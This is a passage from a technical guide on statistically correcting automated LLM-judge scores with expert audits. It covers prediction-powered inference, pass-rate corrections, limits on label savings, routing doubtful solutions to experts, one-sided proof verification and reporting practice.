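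Suppose the automated scores of 10,000 solutions average 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 200 randomly chosen solutions, the expert scores average 0.11 lower than the automated scores. The estimated average expert score for all 10,000 solutions is then 0.62 − 0.11, or 0.51.

Reporting only the experts' average on the 200 solutions would ignore any chance difference between those solutions and the full set. Suppose the experts' average is 0.53, and the automated average is 0.64 on the same 200 solutions but 0.62 on the full set. The audited solutions were then probably slightly better than the rest by chance, so the correction lowers the experts' average by 0.02, to 0.51.

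Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ audited solutions + variance of the automated scores ÷ all solutions)

If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 and correlate at 0.80, the margin is 0.036, compared with 0.055 for the experts' average alone. If they correlate at 0.30, the margin is 0.066, because the scorer adds more noise than information.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the automated scores a weight:

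estimate = experts' average + weight × (automated average on all solutions − automated average on the audited ones)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the scorer's results. The best weight depends on the data and is close to the correlation when both sets of scores have the same spread. With a large enough audit, a bad scorer then does essentially no harm. At a correlation of 0.30, the weight is about 0.3 and the margin is 0.053, slightly narrower than with the experts alone.

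In Fiedler's biology test, this method with a separate audit for each system estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points. Both estimates correctly put Gemma ahead, but by nearly three times the true margin. The method gives poor graders little weight, so the estimates depended mostly on the audited answers, and an unrepresentative sample of those answers could have affected both.

### Choosing between the corrections

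*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the pass-rate correction for pass-or-fail scores when samples are large. It is the better default when experts have reviewed a random sample of the solutions being evaluated.

The pass-rate correction is useful when the audited set is easier or harder than the one being scored. Suppose a scorer has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on both sets. In the audited set, experts judge 40% of solutions good and the scorer passes 42%, an average difference of −2 points. In a harder set where 10% are good, the scorer passes 18%. Adding the old difference gives 16%, while the pass-rate correction gives the true 10%.

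Lee and colleagues give this as the main reason for preferring the pass-rate correction. The correction depends on the scorer's error rates staying the same when the tasks get harder, and evidence from hard mathematics problems suggests that they often don't. A few fresh expert reviews on the new set are therefore more useful than the choice of formula.

Neither method requires knowing why the scorer makes mistakes, which is an advantage over adjusting for one suspected bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried removing the effect of length from a grader's preferences. In one collection of machine-written summaries, length correlated with human scores at 0.79, so the adjustment removed useful information and made the grader worse at finding the best summaries. The adjustment helped only where people did not share the grader's preference for length.

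Both corrections also assume that nobody has used the audited solutions to improve the scorer. If someone adjusts the scorer's prompt until its scores match 200 expert scores, the remaining difference on those 200 will understate its error on other solutions. Splitting the labels between building the scorer and correcting its results avoids this, but leaves fewer labels for each. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) instead trains on part of the labels, corrects with the rest, and rotates the parts so that every label is used for both. This gives more precise results than a single split.

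### How many expert labels a scorer can save

Suppose automated scores have a correlation of r with expert scores. They then account for a share r² of the variation in the expert scores, and scoring a very large number of solutions makes that part almost certain. The experts' reviews still have to settle the remaining 1 − r². The best possible saving is therefore a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

| Correlation | Largest saving | What 200 reviews are worth |
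|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 times | 267 reviews |
| 0.80 | 2.8 times | 556 reviews |
| 0.90 | 5.3 times | 1,053 reviews |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times | 2,051 reviews |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail scores no unbiased method can do better with a random audit. The saving also depends on how hard the tasks are. The scorer with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a correlation of 0.79 with experts when 40% of solutions are good, but only 0.50 when 5% are. It can therefore save almost two-thirds of the expert labels on the easier tasks but only a quarter on the harder ones.

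Noise in the expert scores lowers the limit further. If a single expert's scores have a reliability of 0.60, r² cannot exceed 0.60, as long as the grader's errors are independent of the expert's. Even a perfect grader would then reduce the required expert sample by a factor of only 2.5.

Scorers built from very few human labels may save hardly any expert labelling. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than 100 human ratings to choose and combine criteria for a new task. With Qwen3-32B, its scorers beat the alternatives on all five tasks tested, but their rank correlations with people (Kendall's tau) were only 0.15 to 0.38. If the scores followed bell curves, those would correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.23 to 0.56, which would reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of 1.05 to 1.5.

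### When the grader is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues' main result applies to new models that may be better than any available grader. If the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the model's solutions, r² is at most 0.5, so the grader can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many solutions it scores.

Suppose a model gets 90% of its solutions right and a grader gets 90% of its verdicts right. If the grader's errors are evenly divided, out of 1,000 solutions it wrongly fails 50 of the 900 good ones and wrongly passes 50 of the 100 bad ones. Its correlation with the experts is only 0.44, so combining its scores with 200 expert reviews gives about the same precision as 249 expert reviews alone.

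In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading 2024 models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 replaced experts in comparing chatbot answers. Using a grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, to slightly more than two for Llama 3 70B.

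The limit applies only when judging the work is about as hard as doing it. If a grader makes a fraction e of the model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2 ÷ e, so a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert grades needed by up to a factor of four. A reference solution can help even more. The short-answer matcher of Luong and colleagues has a correlation of about 0.975 with human verdicts, which could reduce the number by a factor of 20. Grading proofs without a reference is much closer to the situation that Dorner and colleagues describe.

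### Which solutions experts should see

The corrections fix an average but leave every individual score as it was. Someone who has to accept or reject particular solutions can improve the decisions themselves by sending the most doubtful cases to experts. Each way of choosing them has a blind spot:

| Send to an expert if | Most useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Graders disagree | Questions with one right answer | Mistakes that the graders share |
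| A grader's repeated scores vary, or it assigns its score a low probability | Cases with only one grader | Confident mistakes |
| The score is close to the pass mark | Pass-or-fail decisions | Large errors far from the mark |
| The score is among the highest | Choosing the best solution, or checking a trained model | Good work with low scores |

A scorer's error matters for a pass-or-fail decision only if it moves the solution across the pass mark. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the pass mark is 6. If high and low scores are otherwise equally plausible, a solution scored 6.5 has a 31% chance of belonging below the mark, while one scored 8 has a 2% chance. The harm each kind of mistake would do also matters, so a software team may prefer to check every passing solution on a security-critical task, even when all the graders agree.

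Flagging solutions on which graders disagreed worked well for the physics questions described earlier but failed for essays. A team should therefore test a flag on solutions that experts have already reviewed, and keep it only if it finds more errors than choosing at random.

### One-sided verification

In research, good solutions are often rare and losing one is costly, while experts have time to read only a few candidates. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set a limit on the share of good solutions a filter may reject, such as 5%, and then try to reject as many bad ones as possible. The workload follows from

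reviews per good solution found = 1 + [(1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)] ÷ (base rate × sensitivity)

Their method, OSVerify, relies on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding an error in a long argument. A model splits a proof into halves and then quarters, and looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with the full text available. Further model calls then classify each suspected error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The filter rejects the proof if any one error is classified as serious often enough.

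On research-level problems, judging suspected errors separated good proofs from bad ones better than judging whole proofs. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Asking the same model to vote repeatedly on the whole proof eventually stopped helping.

The next table applies the formula to the published results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, assuming that 5% of solutions are good and that each filter rejects 5% of the good ones.

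| Filter | Reviews per good solution, Putnam problems | Reviews per good solution, research problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a trained error checker | 3.1 | 8.5 |

Across three problem sets, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer bad solutions than repeated voting did, or 57% fewer with extra training. The results on one set, the Putnam problems, may exaggerate the benefit. The good solutions in that set were official ones and the bad ones came from AI models, so the filter could have learned to recognise who wrote a proof. Part of the training data also came from the same collection. Excluding the Putnam problems, the average reduction is about 42% without the extra training and 43% with it, so OSVerify still helps considerably but the training adds almost nothing.

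Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same good solutions on which they measured the losses, so the filter could reject more than 5% of good work on new problems. To be 95% confident that it rejects no more than 5%, a team would have to test it on about 60 other good solutions and see it accept all of them.

With stronger models, the filter also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints examined, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision, which shows that a real error in a proof may need only a repair and is not by itself grounds for rejection.

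### Keeping a random sample beside the flagged one

Experts cannot estimate the scorer's overall error rate from flagged solutions alone, because those solutions were selected for being doubtful. Suppose graders disagree on 200 of 1,000 solutions, and experts review all 200 and find 60 wrong scores. Applying that 30% error rate to the whole set would give an estimate of 300 errors, while assuming the other 800 scores are right would give 60.

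Experts therefore also need to review a random sample of the unflagged solutions. If they check 100 of the 800 and find five errors, the estimated total is 100 errors, with 60 among the flagged solutions and 40 (5% of 800) among the unflagged ones. The interval for five in 100 runs from about 2% to 11%, so the unflagged solutions could contain between 18 and 90 errors. Any overall result needs to weight the two groups, just as an ordinary audit weights its score bands.

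The random sample is also the only protection against mistakes that a flag cannot detect. In the panel study described earlier, all nine graders misjudged some of the same items, and a rule based on disagreement could not have sent those items to an expert. Dorner and colleagues warn of a related bias when a grader may abstain if its confidence is low. If it abstains more often on one system's good solutions than on another's, leaving those cases out biases the comparison.

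A team with time for 200 reviews might use 120 for flagged solutions and 80 for random ones. The best split depends on whether the team mainly wants to correct individual decisions or report an accurate average. In either case, cutting the random sample to almost nothing would leave the team unable to tell whether its flags were working.

### What to report and when to repeat the audit

Fiedler's checklist for model-based graders covers much of what a reader needs to judge a corrected result. With the additions that routing requires, a report should give:

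- the question that experts answered, and how the audited solutions were chosen
- the scorer's exact version, prompt and rubric, and the date
- the raw and corrected results, with the name of the correction
- sensitivity and specificity for each system, with their intervals and the number of good and bad solutions behind them
- whether each system had its own audit, and if not, the evidence that the scorer's error rates are the same
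- the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers, such as the choice of tasks, the audit and repeated grader runs
- separate counts and error rates for flagged and randomly chosen solutions.

If sensitivity and specificity are low or differ greatly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim. Trying several corrections and publishing the most favourable one would make the result less reliable than the raw score.

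If the team changes the scorer, it often doesn't need new expert reviews, because it can run the new version on solutions that experts have already judged, as long as nobody used those solutions to tune the scorer. The team does need new reviews if it changes the AI system that generates the solutions, because the new system's mistakes may be easier or harder for the scorer to detect. It also needs them if the tasks get harder, if the experts have a new question to answer, or after any round of training or selection that used the score. Between these changes, a few random reviews in every batch can show when the scorer's errors have started to change.
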